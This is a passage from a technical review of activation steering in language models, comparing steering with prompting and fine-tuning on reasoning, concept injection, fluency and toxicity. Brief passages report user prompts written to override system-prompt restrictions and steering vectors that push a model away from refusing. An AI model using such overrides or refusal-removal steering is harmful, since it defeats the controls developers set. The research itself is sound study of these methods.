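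Bas and Novak also found no easy way to predict which behaviours would respond to steering. The separation between positive and negative examples barely correlated with the strength of the steered behaviour (r = −0.05). Braun found that separability did predict steering's effect, but the results may differ because he divided the distance between the two groups by their spread.

Formatting instructions should in principle suit steering, since a program can check whether a model has followed them. In 2024 Stolfo and colleagues applied steering to such instructions, including limits on the number of sentences in an answer. Bas and Novak got erratic results for style. Steering worked well for double spacing but often did worse than a prompt for capital letters. They also derived their vectors from contrasting prompts rather than real user requests, so their results are only indirect evidence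 about instruction following in ordinary use.

### Judging the form of an argument

Language models, like people, tend to label an argument valid when its conclusion is believable. But an argument can be invalid and have a true conclusion, as in "All dogs are animals; poodles are animals; therefore poodles are dogs", or be valid and have a false one, as in "All birds can fly; penguins are birds; therefore penguins can fly". Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to steer models away from this bias towards believable conclusions.

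They paired 2,780 English syllogisms with abstract versions in which letters replace the content words, as in "All X are Y". For each of five or six middle layers, they trained a small neural network, an Abstractor, to take the activation on an ordinary syllogism and predict one from an abstract syllogism of the same validity. The model then reads each syllogism twice. The first pass supplies the activation a at the last token, from which the Abstractor computes a target â. In the second pass, each token's activation moves part of the way towards that target:

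a′ = (1 − α)a + αâ

The strength α increases over the course of the syllogism, to a maximum of about 0.4 to 0.6 in the best settings. Unlike steering with a CAA vector, this steering depends on the input.

The team scored models by bias-penalised accuracy, which multiplies accuracy by one minus the gap between two groups of questions: those where logic and plausibility agree, and those where they conflict. A model that gets 95% of the first group and 65% of the second has an accuracy of 80% and a gap of 0.30, so it scores 80 × 0.70, or 56. A coin flip scores about 50. These are the English scores:

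| Model | No steering | Steering | Fine-tuning | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 50.8 | 94.99 | 98.57 | 81.65 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 51.8 | 98.25 | 98.78 | 69.92 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.2 | 94.77 | 88.09 | 34.25 |

(The last three columns come from one of three test splits, and the first is an average over all of them.)

The penalty makes these gains larger than the gains in plain accuracy. Qwen's accuracy rose by only about 15 points. Steering did about as well as fine-tuning on Gemma, worse on Qwen and better on Mistral. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering, often led to an elaborate defence of the believable answer. But the prompt also told the models to be concise, and none of the three had the specialised training that reasoning models get, so the comparison probably understates what written reasoning can do.

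The Abstractors learned more than English wording. Without further training, they raised the average score across six other widely used languages, including Russian and Chinese, from 47.8 to 85.6. They also raised the average in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu from 52.0 to 68.4.

Steering the models to ignore whether statements are believable made them worse at factual questions, as expected. On a multilingual version of MMLU, accuracy in factual subjects such as geography and world history fell sharply as the steering grew stronger. Accuracy in abstract algebra and formal logic fell less, but it still fell on average, so the gain on syllogisms apparently didn't carry over to exam questions about logic. Maraia and colleagues suggest switching the steering off for factual tasks, which is easy in a test made up only of syllogisms but harder in a conversation that mixes arguments with facts.

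### Making base models reason

A base model has learned to predict text. Developers turn it into a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, in either of two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the model tries problems and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. In distillation, the model learns to imitate chains that a stronger model wrote. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, asked how much of the resulting improvement steering could reproduce in the base model. Their method has three steps:

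1. Train a very small SAE on the reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence. With only 5 to 15 features, it sorts sentences into broad types of reasoning step, such as checking a result.
2. For each type, train a steering vector that makes the base model's next token more like the reasoning model's. A small network sets the strength.
3. Run both models side by side. Where they would choose different tokens, use the SAE to find which type of step the reasoning model is taking, and steer the base model with that type's vector.

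Three of the reasoning models came from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, which makes them easy to compare. These are accuracies on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems:

| Reasoning model | Training | Base (%) | Steered base (%) | Reasoning model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 |
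| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 |

Venhoff and colleagues found that steering closed an average of 76% of the gap between base models and reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, across four model sizes and three sets of math problems. They report 11% for distilled models, but that figure appears to include QwQ, and the four purely distilled models average about 8.5%. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use types of reasoning that the base model already has, while distillation teaches new ones.

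The directions of the vectors mattered. In two tests where the full method closed about 77% of the gap, random vectors of the same length made the base model perform worse than it did without steering. Choosing the type of step at random closed only 20–28% of the gap.

The steered base model doesn't reason independently, though, because the reasoning model runs throughout. Each disagreement between the two marks a place where the base model is about to diverge from the reasoning model. That signal might help a lot, but it can't explain the whole gain, because the distilled models supplied the same signal and had much less effect. At 32 billion parameters, the team steered about 23% of tokens with the distilled model and only 12% with the one trained by reinforcement learning. The poor results for distillation are harder to interpret, because they could mean that the base model lacks the abilities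 or, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, that their training procedure failed to find the right vectors.

### Shortening chains of thought

Steering can also make a reasoning model write less. Such models often check a result several times or start over after finding the answer, and each extra token adds time and expense. In *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025) paired the model's own solutions to 50 problems with concise ones by GPT-4o. They averaged the differences between activations at the last token, then added the resulting vector at every token the model wrote.

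| Model | Test | Accuracy before → after (%) | Tokens before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 88.8 → 89.0 | 3,984 → 1,543 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 88.6 → 88.6 | 1,080 → 536 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MATH500 | 89.2 → 89.2 | 3,554 → 2,353 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | GSM8K | 89.1 → 89.3 | 2,610 → 850 |
| QwQ-32B | MATH500 | 93.8 → 94.2 | 4,508 → 2,222 |
| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 96.5 → 96.4 | 1,530 → 830 |

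Length fell by between 34% and 67%, while accuracy hardly changed. The largest gain, 0.4 points on MATH500, amounts to two questions out of 500. The method is therefore a useful improvement in efficiency, but not in reasoning. The 50 problems used to build the vector came from the test benchmarks, which might have inflated the results. However, a vector built from GSM8K worked almost as well on MATH500 (88.8% accuracy and 1,631 tokens), so leakage probably had little effect.

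Azizi and colleagues say that an 8-billion-parameter model ran 2.73 times as fast on MATH500, but it wrote only a third fewer tokens, which should make it about 1.5 times as fast. The reported speedup may belong to the 7-billion-parameter model, whose output shrank by 61%.

To choose the steering strength γ, the team limited the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered predictions to ε = 0.001. If one unit of steering changes the logits by a vector of length a, and the change is close to linear, the limit gives

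γ = 2√ε / a

With a = 0.2, for example, γ would be about 0.32, minus a small correction for curvature in the full formula. In a sweep of strengths on one model, the formula's value was close to the point where accuracy started to fall. The formula therefore avoids a search for the right strength but leaves little margin for error. Its guarantee also covers only one token at a time. Because the method steers every token and later tokens draw on earlier ones, the total change over a chain of thousands of tokens could be much larger.

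Venhoff and colleagues report that R1-Distill-Llama-8B solved 94% of MATH500 within a limit of 2,048 tokens. That figure may be too high, because the same model averaged 3,554 tokens in the table above. If its true accuracy within the limit is lower, steering closed a larger share of the gap between the base model and R1-Distill-Llama-8B than they calculated. But this would hardly change the conclusion for that model, because steering raised the base model's accuracy by only 0.8 points.

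### Bringing out abilities or adding them

A single steering vector can store little knowledge. Cui and Chen note that one for a 7-billion-parameter model takes up less than 10 kilobytes. The small effects on science questions are consistent with this limit, and so are the weak results for distilled reasoning, if the base models lack what distillation adds.

However, steering can fail even when the model has the knowledge, as the Marie Curie example shows. The elicitation hypothesis therefore predicts where steering will fail better than where it will succeed. It is also hard to refute with gains alone, because someone can explain almost any gain afterwards as a hidden ability. A fair test needs a separate estimate of what the model can do.

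Maraia and colleagues measured each unsteered model's accuracy on abstract syllogisms, which gives an estimate of how well it reasons without the distraction of content. If steering only removed that distraction, a steered model should do no better on ordinary syllogisms than the unsteered model does on abstract ones. In English, all six models did better, by 4% to 17% in relative terms. Qwen-2.5-7B got 83% of the abstract syllogisms right without steering and about 96% of the ordinary ones with it.

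This counts against the simplest form of the hypothesis, but the abstract test may understate Mistral-7B's ability. The model recognised every valid abstract syllogism but only about 71% of the invalid ones, so it answered "valid" too often. Correcting that tendency would raise its accuracy without giving it any new skill.

The Abstractors might also have learned to judge validity themselves. For a model of this size, each Abstractor has roughly 9 million weights, while a steering vector has only a few thousand numbers, and each is trained using the correct labels. All the syllogisms follow one of 24 logical forms, and the team balanced the training and test splits by validity but did not reserve any forms for testing. An Abstractor could therefore learn which forms are valid and steer the model towards the correct answer. When the team trained separate Abstractors for valid and invalid arguments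 and used the correct label to choose between them, accuracy reached about 100% in the widely used languages, which shows that steering can determine the answer. Testing the Abstractors on logical forms they had never seen would show whether they use the model's own ability to judge validity or replace it.

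## Comparisons with prompting, fine-tuning and uninterpreted directions

Prompting is a simpler way to change a model's behavior than steering or ablation, and it did better in several comparisons with steering. A few worked examples in the prompt raised LLaMA-7B's truthfulness score more than inference-time intervention did, and a short role description beat a steering vector at imitating Marie Curie. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared a dozen methods on hundreds of concepts. Prompting scored highest, and SAE features scored less than a fifth as much as prompting.

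### The AxBench ranking

A concept in AxBench is a short description, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", taken from automatically written labels for SAE features in two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. AxBench uses 500 labels from each of two layers per model. In the steering task, the model must follow an ordinary instruction while including the concept in its answer. For every concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that contained it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary answers for contrast.

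Each steering method then had ten new instructions per concept, five for choosing the best of 14 strengths and five for the final score. A language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but one with ratings of 2, 2 and 0 scores 0. If one answer in nine scored 1.5 and the rest scored 0, a method would average about 0.17.

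For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini wrote a prompt for each concept. The fine-tuning baselines were full fine-tuning, LoRA and LoReFT. LoRA trains small matrices that adjust the model's weights, and LoReFT trains a small edit to the model's activations. The paper also introduced a new method, ReFT-r1, which trains one direction both to detect a concept and to steer towards it. The last column of the table gives scores for a separate task, detecting whether a text contains the concept, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

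| Method | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.68 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.91 |

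(Each figure averages the layers tested.)

Prompting improved by half on the larger model, while the difference of means and the SAE features did not improve. When the methods were compared on each concept, the SAE feature lost to prompting 94.5% of the time and to the difference of means 58.7% of the time.

How well a method detected a concept was a poor guide to how well it steered towards it. The linear probe was among the best at detection but almost the worst at steering. Picking the SAE feature that best detected each concept in the training examples raised average detection from 0.70 to 0.92 but lowered the steering score from 0.165 to 0.157. This result also matters for inference-time intervention, which chooses attention heads by how well their probes classify.

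AxBench's ranking is less general than it looks. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) objects that concepts taken from SAE features are often very fine-grained, and that the instructions are sampled at random rather than chosen to test particular concepts. Wu, Arora and colleagues themselves say that the automatic labels lean towards individual words and miss abstract ideas, so the SAEs' low score partly reflects bad labels. The SAEs for the smaller model were also trained on its base version, not the instruction-tuned version that the team steered.

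AxBench also tests control over a model rather than improvement. It measures how well a method can impose an arbitrary topic, such as a bridge, on the model's answers. A method could do badly at that and still remove a bias or an unwanted habit.

### Better-chosen SAE features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, attributed the SAEs' low score to the choice of features. The usual labels describe what activates a feature, but a feature that responds to a word doesn't necessarily make the model write about it. When the team amplified an early-layer feature in Gemma-2-2B that responded strongly to the word "primary", the model eventually produced "school school school", as if it had just read "primary". Amplifying a later-layer feature for hair produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

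Their output score tests for this difference with a single run of the model:

1. Multiply the feature's direction by the model's output matrix, and list the 20 tokens that it promotes most.
2. Give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and amplify the feature strongly.
3. Find the listed token that now ranks highest, and multiply its probability by a factor that shrinks as its rank gets worse.

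A high score means that the feature pushes the model towards the words it seems to stand for. Features rarely scored high on both this test and a matching test of what they respond to. High scores on the first test were more common in late layers, and high scores on the second were more common in early layers.

Arad and colleagues kept only SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 and got AxBench scores of 0.546 and 0.470 on the two layers of Gemma-2-9B, about three times the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu, Arora and colleagues had reported for SAEs. The filter accounts for only part of this improvement, since rerunning the benchmark without it gave 0.293 and 0.387. At the later layer, three-quarters of the improvement appeared without the filter. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain the higher unfiltered scores. In either case, small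 gaps in the AxBench ranking are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

Filtering also drops a concept from the SAE average if its feature fails the threshold, whereas the rival methods' averages cover all the concepts. The result shows that some SAE features steer well and that a test that takes little compute can find them. But someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept may find that its feature failed.

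Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, focused on the labels instead. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag questions with topics such as "baseball", to match each tag to the SAE feature whose activity best predicted it. After dropping rare tags and features with low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches per forum. On several forums, these features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, but prompting still worked better.

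Here too, the concepts were ones for which the SAE was known to have a good feature, and they were simpler than AxBench's. Prompting also scored higher on these concepts than on AxBench's. But their simplicity can't explain all of the SAE features' improvement, because the features nearly closed the gap with prompting on the rating for the concept's presence. Their overall score was still lower because of its other components. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering an exercise in "controlled damage" and think it is more useful for research than for products.

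*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) suggests another reason single features do poorly. SAEs often split one concept across several similar features, and selecting the features with the highest statistical scores can leave out useful ones.

### Vectors found by optimization

An engineer can also skip the SAE and train the steering vector directly. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, introduced a training method called reference-free preference steering, or RePS. It uses pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. With the vector added, training raises

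β × (mean log-probability per token of the concept answer) − (mean log-probability per token of the plain answer)

The weight β is larger when the unsteered model assigns the concept answer a low probability. A second term instead removes any positive component along the vector from the activations and trains the model to prefer the plain answer. Together, the two terms train the vector to introduce the concept when it is added and remove the concept when it is projected out. Training also draws the steering strength at random so that the vector works over a range of strengths.

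These are the scores on Gemma-2-9B from the three teams that used AxBench's own concepts:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| Vector trained with RePS | 0.892 | 0.624 |
| Vector trained to reproduce concept answers | 0.788 | 0.580 |
| SAE features with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| SAE features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
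| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, original run | 0.191 | 0.140 |

A trained vector and a difference of means are each a single direction added at one layer, so the large gap between them must come from how researchers found the direction. Most of the gap came from training the direction at all, and the preference objective added a smaller amount. The details of training also mattered a lot. The "supervised steering vector" that scored near zero in the AxBench ranking was also trained to reproduce concept answers, but without random strengths during training or the same search over settings.

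On the earlier layer of the 2-billion-parameter model, the RePS vector beat prompting by 0.756 to 0.698. It fell behind in every other case, including Gemma-3-27B, where prompting scored 1.547 and the vector 1.269. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports outperforming prompting on both Gemma-2 models with interventions trained to mimic what a prompt does to the activations, though responses from the smaller model became noticeably less relevant to the instruction. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) finds that prompting stops improving on Gemma-2-9B while trained vectors continue to benefit from larger models. It is therefore still unclear, at least on Gemma-2, whether prompting or steering works best, but the steering methods that compete with prompting all involve training on examples.

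One clear advantage of steering over prompting is that users find it harder to override. Wu, Yu and colleagues took 20 rules that a developer might put in a system prompt, such as whether to include a telephone number. They tried to stop the model from following these rules while users wrote prompts designed to override the restriction. On Gemma-3-27B, a restriction in the system prompt scored 0.275 out of 2 and a steering vector scored 0.734. The system prompt scored much higher on the 2-billion-parameter model, at 0.774, probably because the smaller model is worse at following instructions, including the attacker's. Without an attack, prompting suppressed concepts better than steering on every model.

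### Automatic steering on exam questions

AxBench scores answers for relevance and fluency but not correctness. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) measures correctness in its tests of Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. A user describes a behaviour in words, and the tool generates contrasting examples, finds SAE features that distinguish them, and optimizes how strongly to activate those features.

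The team chose 14 behaviours, such as being humorous or diplomatic, and had two Llama models reason step by step through 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer from 1 to 5 on how coherent it was and how well it showed the behaviour.

| Model | Measure | Control | Prompting | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | Behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
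| | Coherence | 4.57 | 4.62 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| | Accuracy (%) | 64.1 | 66.2 | 46.3 | 52.9 |
| Llama-70B | Behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| | Coherence | 4.94 | 4.94 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| | Accuracy (%) | 85.5 | 86.9 | 73.4 | 79.0 |

Auto Steer changed behaviour more than prompting did, but accuracy was 20 points lower than with prompting on the small model and 13 to 14 points lower on the large one (about 18 and 12 points below the control). The loss varied a lot between behaviours. Steering the 8-billion-parameter model to be educational cut its accuracy to 24.7%, no better than guessing, whereas steering it to be concise left accuracy at 60.8%. Formatting may explain some of the loss, because an answer without the required answer tag counted as wrong, but most of the answers missing the tag were incoherent.

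The case for prompting is weaker than the accuracy figures suggest. On the 70-billion-parameter model, prompting moved the behaviour score by only 0.02 points, and a prompt that barely changes the model's behaviour will do little harm. Sprejer and colleagues argue that the steering mechanism causes the damage, not the behaviours, because prompting for the same behaviours was harmless. That inference holds only if the prompts produced the behaviours to a similar degree as steering did.

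They also tested only the tool's default strength. On either model, a weaker setting might have kept most of the behaviour with a much smaller loss of performance, since in theory the gains grow linearly with strength and the losses quadratically. The study covers one steering method, one benchmark and one model family, and nobody checked the automatic ratings against human ones. It shows that a user who accepted the vendor's settings would have gotten a much worse model, but not whether feature steering has to reduce performance this much.

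On the small model, adding a prompt to Auto Steer improved all three measures in the table compared with Auto Steer alone.

### Steering and prompting together

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, found a similar benefit from combining steering and prompting in a task closer to ordinary use. They had 13 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, summarize chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They controlled topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity with difference-of-means vectors built from 100 pairs of texts per property. For comparison, they added a sentence to the prompt asking for more or less of the property.

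When the smallest Llama model summarized news with a neutral prompt, the average sentiment was −0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1. Asking for an optimistic summary raised it to 0.27. Steering raised it to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and to 0.79 at a strength of 2. Prompting worked better than steering for making the text harder to read. Larger models responded more to both methods, but especially to prompting, so the two methods ended up about equal.

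Prompts hardly affected the quality of the summaries, as measured by perplexity, repetition and similarity to reference summaries. Steering lowered quality substantially at strengths above 2. Before the text broke down, strong steering made the models invent facts to suit the requested tone, such as happy events that were not in the article. Readability vectors caused less of this than sentiment vectors, presumably because a writer can simplify a sentence without changing what it claims.

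With prompting and steering combined, Gemma 12B reached a sentiment of about 0.5 in either direction at a steering strength of 0.5, while steering alone needed about 1.5. If damage grows with the square of the strength, as the quadratic theory holds, a third of the strength would do about a ninth of the damage. This estimate is rough, because at equal strengths above 1 the combination could harm quality more than steering alone. Still, Braun and colleagues judged that a prompt plus moderate steering gave the best balance of control and quality.

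They relied on automatic measures of quality, which can miss subtle invented facts, and chose the layers by rule of thumb. They also gave each prompt only one level of emphasis, but could choose among several strengths for the vectors. A more insistent prompt might have narrowed the gap on the smaller models. *Steer Like the LLM* supports the general finding, since adding steering to a prompt consistently improved instruction following, though it made certain models somewhat less coherent.

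### Sieve and the lack of tests in working software

Researchers made up the task in all of these comparisons, but Sieve, a project from December 2024, started from a company's actual problem. The company wanted a language model to write fuzz tests (which feed a program unusual inputs to expose bugs) without using regular expressions (a notation for matching patterns in text). According to *Sam Marks's Shortform*, the company had apparently already tried better prompts and a second model that rewrote the answers, and had given up on both.

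The Sieve team used SAE features to detect when the model was about to write a regular expression, then steered it away. Tilde Research's *sieve coding* page describes SAEs for three layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained on a billion tokens of Python code and related instructions in about nine hours on an A100 chip. The comparison included directions from supervised probes. Wu, Arora and colleagues call the result Pareto-optimal, meaning that no rival was better on one measure without being worse on another.

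Marks, who led the work on SHIFT, wrote that if the result is true, it is the first known use of SAEs on a problem that arose in practice. The probes are the important baseline, and their performance depends on their training examples. An ordinary program can also easily detect regular expressions, so the company could in principle have rejected lines containing them and had the model try again, though this would have taken more computation. The result is encouraging, but it was reported by the people who built the method.

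Beyond this case, there is almost no public evidence that steering beats cheaper methods in working software. Goodfire describes a project with the Japanese company Rakuten that used SAE features to detect personal data, but detection doesn't change what a model writes, and the account comes from the vendor. Laboratories may use steering in products without publishing comparisons.

### From better performance to the value of understanding

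People often cite successes like SHIFT and Sieve as evidence that understanding a model's internals makes it possible to improve the model. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. The intervention improves the model.
2. Researchers found the intervention by interpreting the model's internals.
3. No method that does without interpretation works as well.

The first premise holds for only some interventions, and whether it holds depends on what a developer would otherwise do. SHIFT made a biased classifier much fairer. Auto Steer made Llama funnier but much worse at exams, so few developers would consider it an improvement.

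The second premise fails more often than the field's vocabulary suggests. Researchers can compute a difference of means without knowing what it represents, and Cui and Chen's painless steering even automates the sorting of the examples. Arad and colleagues' output score is a mixed case because it starts from the words a feature seems to stand for but then selects features by testing what they do.

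A successful intervention doesn't prove that the interpretation behind it was right, or that the interpretation helped. Earlier work on editing facts shows why. Researchers had used causal tracing to find where a model stores a fact. They scrambled the model's representation of the subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, then restored the original activations one place at a time to see where this brought back the right answer. Editing the weights in the layers they found did change the fact, which seemed to confirm the tracing results. But *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that those results barely predicted which layer was best to edit. Edits often worked well in layers where the fact did not seem to be stored.

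Their result concerns one way of locating facts and one kind of edit, so it doesn't necessarily apply to SAE features. In Jørgensen and Hansen's experiment, by contrast, the interpretation did predict what the intervention would do. They matched features to tags using only the texts that activated the features, and the steered models then wrote about the tagged topics. Dropping the output score from their selection made only a modest difference. As Kantamneni and colleagues say in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, beating existing baselines on practical tasks would be evidence that SAE interpretations are valid. Steering can supply some of that evidence even when prompting works better.

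The third premise has the most evidence against it. On AxBench, a vector trained with RePS clearly outscored the best SAE features, even after the filter had removed the concepts that the features handled badly. Nobody had to interpret the trained vector. Training it required 72 pairs of example answers for each concept, but a language model can write those for a few cents.

*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) made a closer comparison by running the same optimization with and without SAE features. It targeted the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks thinking skills from remembering to creating. Optimizing over SAE features scored highest on five of them. On "understand" it scored 0.950, against 0.907 for optimizing the raw activations and 0.752 for CAA. On "evaluate" it scored 1.399, against 1.389 for the raw activations. SAE features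 may therefore be slightly better coordinates for a search. But an optimizer can use them without anyone interpreting them, so even a large lead would have been evidence that SAEs are a useful tool, not that human understanding of the features helps.

SHIFT remains the best candidate for meeting all three premises, because no amount of optimization on the biased labels could have made the classifier ignore gender. But word deletion worked about as well, and it requires understanding the data rather than the network.

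Optimization has the advantage whenever someone can write examples of the desired behaviour, which is possible in nearly every test in this section. Interpretation could do better only where nobody can write such examples, for instance because nobody yet knows what is wrong with the model. A fair test would give two teams the same flawed model and data without telling them the flaw, and let only one team examine the model's internals.

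## Loss of fluency in steered text

AxBench blends fluency into an overall score, so a low score can mean either that steering failed to introduce a concept or that it made the text much less fluent. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) scored concept introduction and fluency separately. When steering introduced a concept, the text usually became much less fluent. With "carrot" as the concept, one steered model wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" and kept repeating it.

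### How the text breaks down

Loops like this tend to appear at high steering strengths. Braun and colleagues found that, as they increased the strength, steered summaries began inventing facts before they began repeating words associated with the steering vector. The table shows their results for steering towards simpler language. GPT-5-mini gave the first three ratings, from 0 to 1, and the last column is the share of neighbouring word pairs that are distinct.

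| Steering strength | Simplicity | Faithfulness to source | Fluency | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

At a steering strength of 0.5, the summaries were as simple as they would get and no less fluent than before steering. At a strength of 2, fluency had fallen by more than half, but anyone who looked only at the simplicity rating would have thought steering still worked.

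A steering vector gives the same push at every token, even after the model has repeated the promoted word many times, which probably contributes to the loops. Wu, Yu and colleagues noticed that, at very high strengths, vectors trained to reproduce example answers led to repeated words or short phrases, while vectors trained with their preference method led to coherent phrases. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) reports that choosing tokens by random sampling had no consistent effect on how often steered text broke down.

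A steered model can also stop doing what the user asked. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered models often abandoned the task to display the target behaviour, and their coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting. Some drift happens even without steering, especially in long texts. In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which tested long fiction based on a Joseph Conrad novel, a language-model judge flagged 50% of passages as degenerate without steering, 44% with prompting and 65% with steering at a constant strength. The story wandered under every method, but incoherent language increased most with constant steering. Steered models also reverted to writing like a chatbot, in one passage giving the number of a suicide helpline.

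Steered models sometimes fail to end their answers. Raj let models write up to 4,096 tokens, and Llama 3.1 8B reached that length without finishing on 7 of 24 prompts when he steered it away from refusing, and on 5 of 24 when he steered it towards hallucination. The steering strengths he used were within his limit on lost capability, but he measured that loss with multiple-choice benchmarks, which can't detect this failure. He also dropped the affected prompts before judging the answers, so his scores for free-form text leave out the worst cases.

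### Sixty concepts and eight models

Macocco and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned versions of SmolLM3-3B and of Qwen3 with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The 60 concepts were everyday words such as "carrot", "kidney" and "golf". Mistral 7B wrote 400 sentences about each concept, which the team used to fine-tune the models with LoRA and to fit three steering methods, ITI, CAA and Linear AcT. Linear AcT scales and shifts activations on other text so that their distribution resembles that of activations on text about the concept. The prompting baseline was a sentence such as "You are an expert of carrots."

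The models then responded to vague requests such as "Describe a place" or "Tell a story". Each combination of model, method and concept produced 1,000 texts of up to 100 tokens. Another language model, OLMo2-32B, rated each text 0, 1 or 2 for presence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the request.

To check the judge, the team rated 1,200 of the texts themselves without knowing which method had produced them. They gave the same fluency rating as the judge in 85% of cases (kappa 0.62). Kappa was 0.78 for the concept's presence. It was only 0.46 for relevance, partly because the judge gave full marks to texts that just restated the request, such as a definition of the word "belief" in reply to "Explain a belief". The study's evidence on drift is therefore weaker than its evidence on fluency.

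In base models, when steering succeeded, the text became much less fluent and relevant. Of the three steering methods, CAA best balanced success against these losses. Prompting and fine-tuning were better than all three at introducing the concept and keeping the text fluent, which agrees with AxBench. Fine-tuning also made the prose more ornate, like the sentences used for training. For example, when asked for a myth, the smallest Qwen model wrote about a lone carrot thriving through a long, dark night.

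### Removing toxicity

Steering worked better than prompting or fine-tuning when the goal was to remove something from the text, such as toxicity. On prompts designed to provoke toxic text, all three steering methods reduced toxicity more than either alternative, often by a wide margin. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) also reports that its best method, a variant of AcT, reduced toxicity about eightfold in Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3 8B.

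The advantage may have more to do with hostile prompts than with removal itself. Wu, Yu and colleagues' vectors suppressed concepts better than prompts only when users tried to override the restriction. An engineered toxic prompt resembles an override attempt because it pulls the model away from an instruction to be polite. Macocco and colleagues also tried to remove only toxicity, and they acknowledge that more sophisticated prompts might have worked better.

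A more serious gap is that the reported fluency ratings come from the injection experiments, not the toxicity experiments. The toxicity judge was told to ignore coherence, so a model that answered a hateful prompt with "carrot carrot carrot" would have gotten full marks. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* warns that automated safety classifiers can mistake such output for successful steering. The result is good evidence that steering reduced toxicity, but not that the steered text was still coherent.

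Adding toxicity is much harder than removing it, at least in models with safety training. Braun and colleagues found that steering Llama 8B towards toxicity had almost no effect at strengths below 2. At higher strengths, the model often repeated toxic words in a loop instead of writing a toxic summary.

### Base and instruction-tuned models

When used to introduce concepts into the output of instruction-tuned models, all three steering methods barely raised the ratings for the concept's presence, and most of the texts were indistinguishable from unsteered ones. The texts were fluent only because steering had changed so little, so a fluency score is informative only alongside a score for the intended effect. The methods were better at removing toxicity, which still worked at least mildly.

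Macocco and colleagues point out that this matters because the models companies deploy as chatbots are instruction-tuned. But other experiments don't support the idea that such models resist steering in general. Raj's vectors reliably changed the answers of his four models, all of which were instruction-tuned. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), which examines how a model chooses which outside program to call, reports that replacing activations changed the logits more in instruction-tuned models than in base models.

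The kind of training also seems to matter. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) reports attempts to steer the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 towards honesty at different stages of its training. The base model had a steering score of 0. The chat version scored 1.8 after the first stage of further training but only 0.3 at the end, and the final reasoning version scored 6.4. All of these effects were small.

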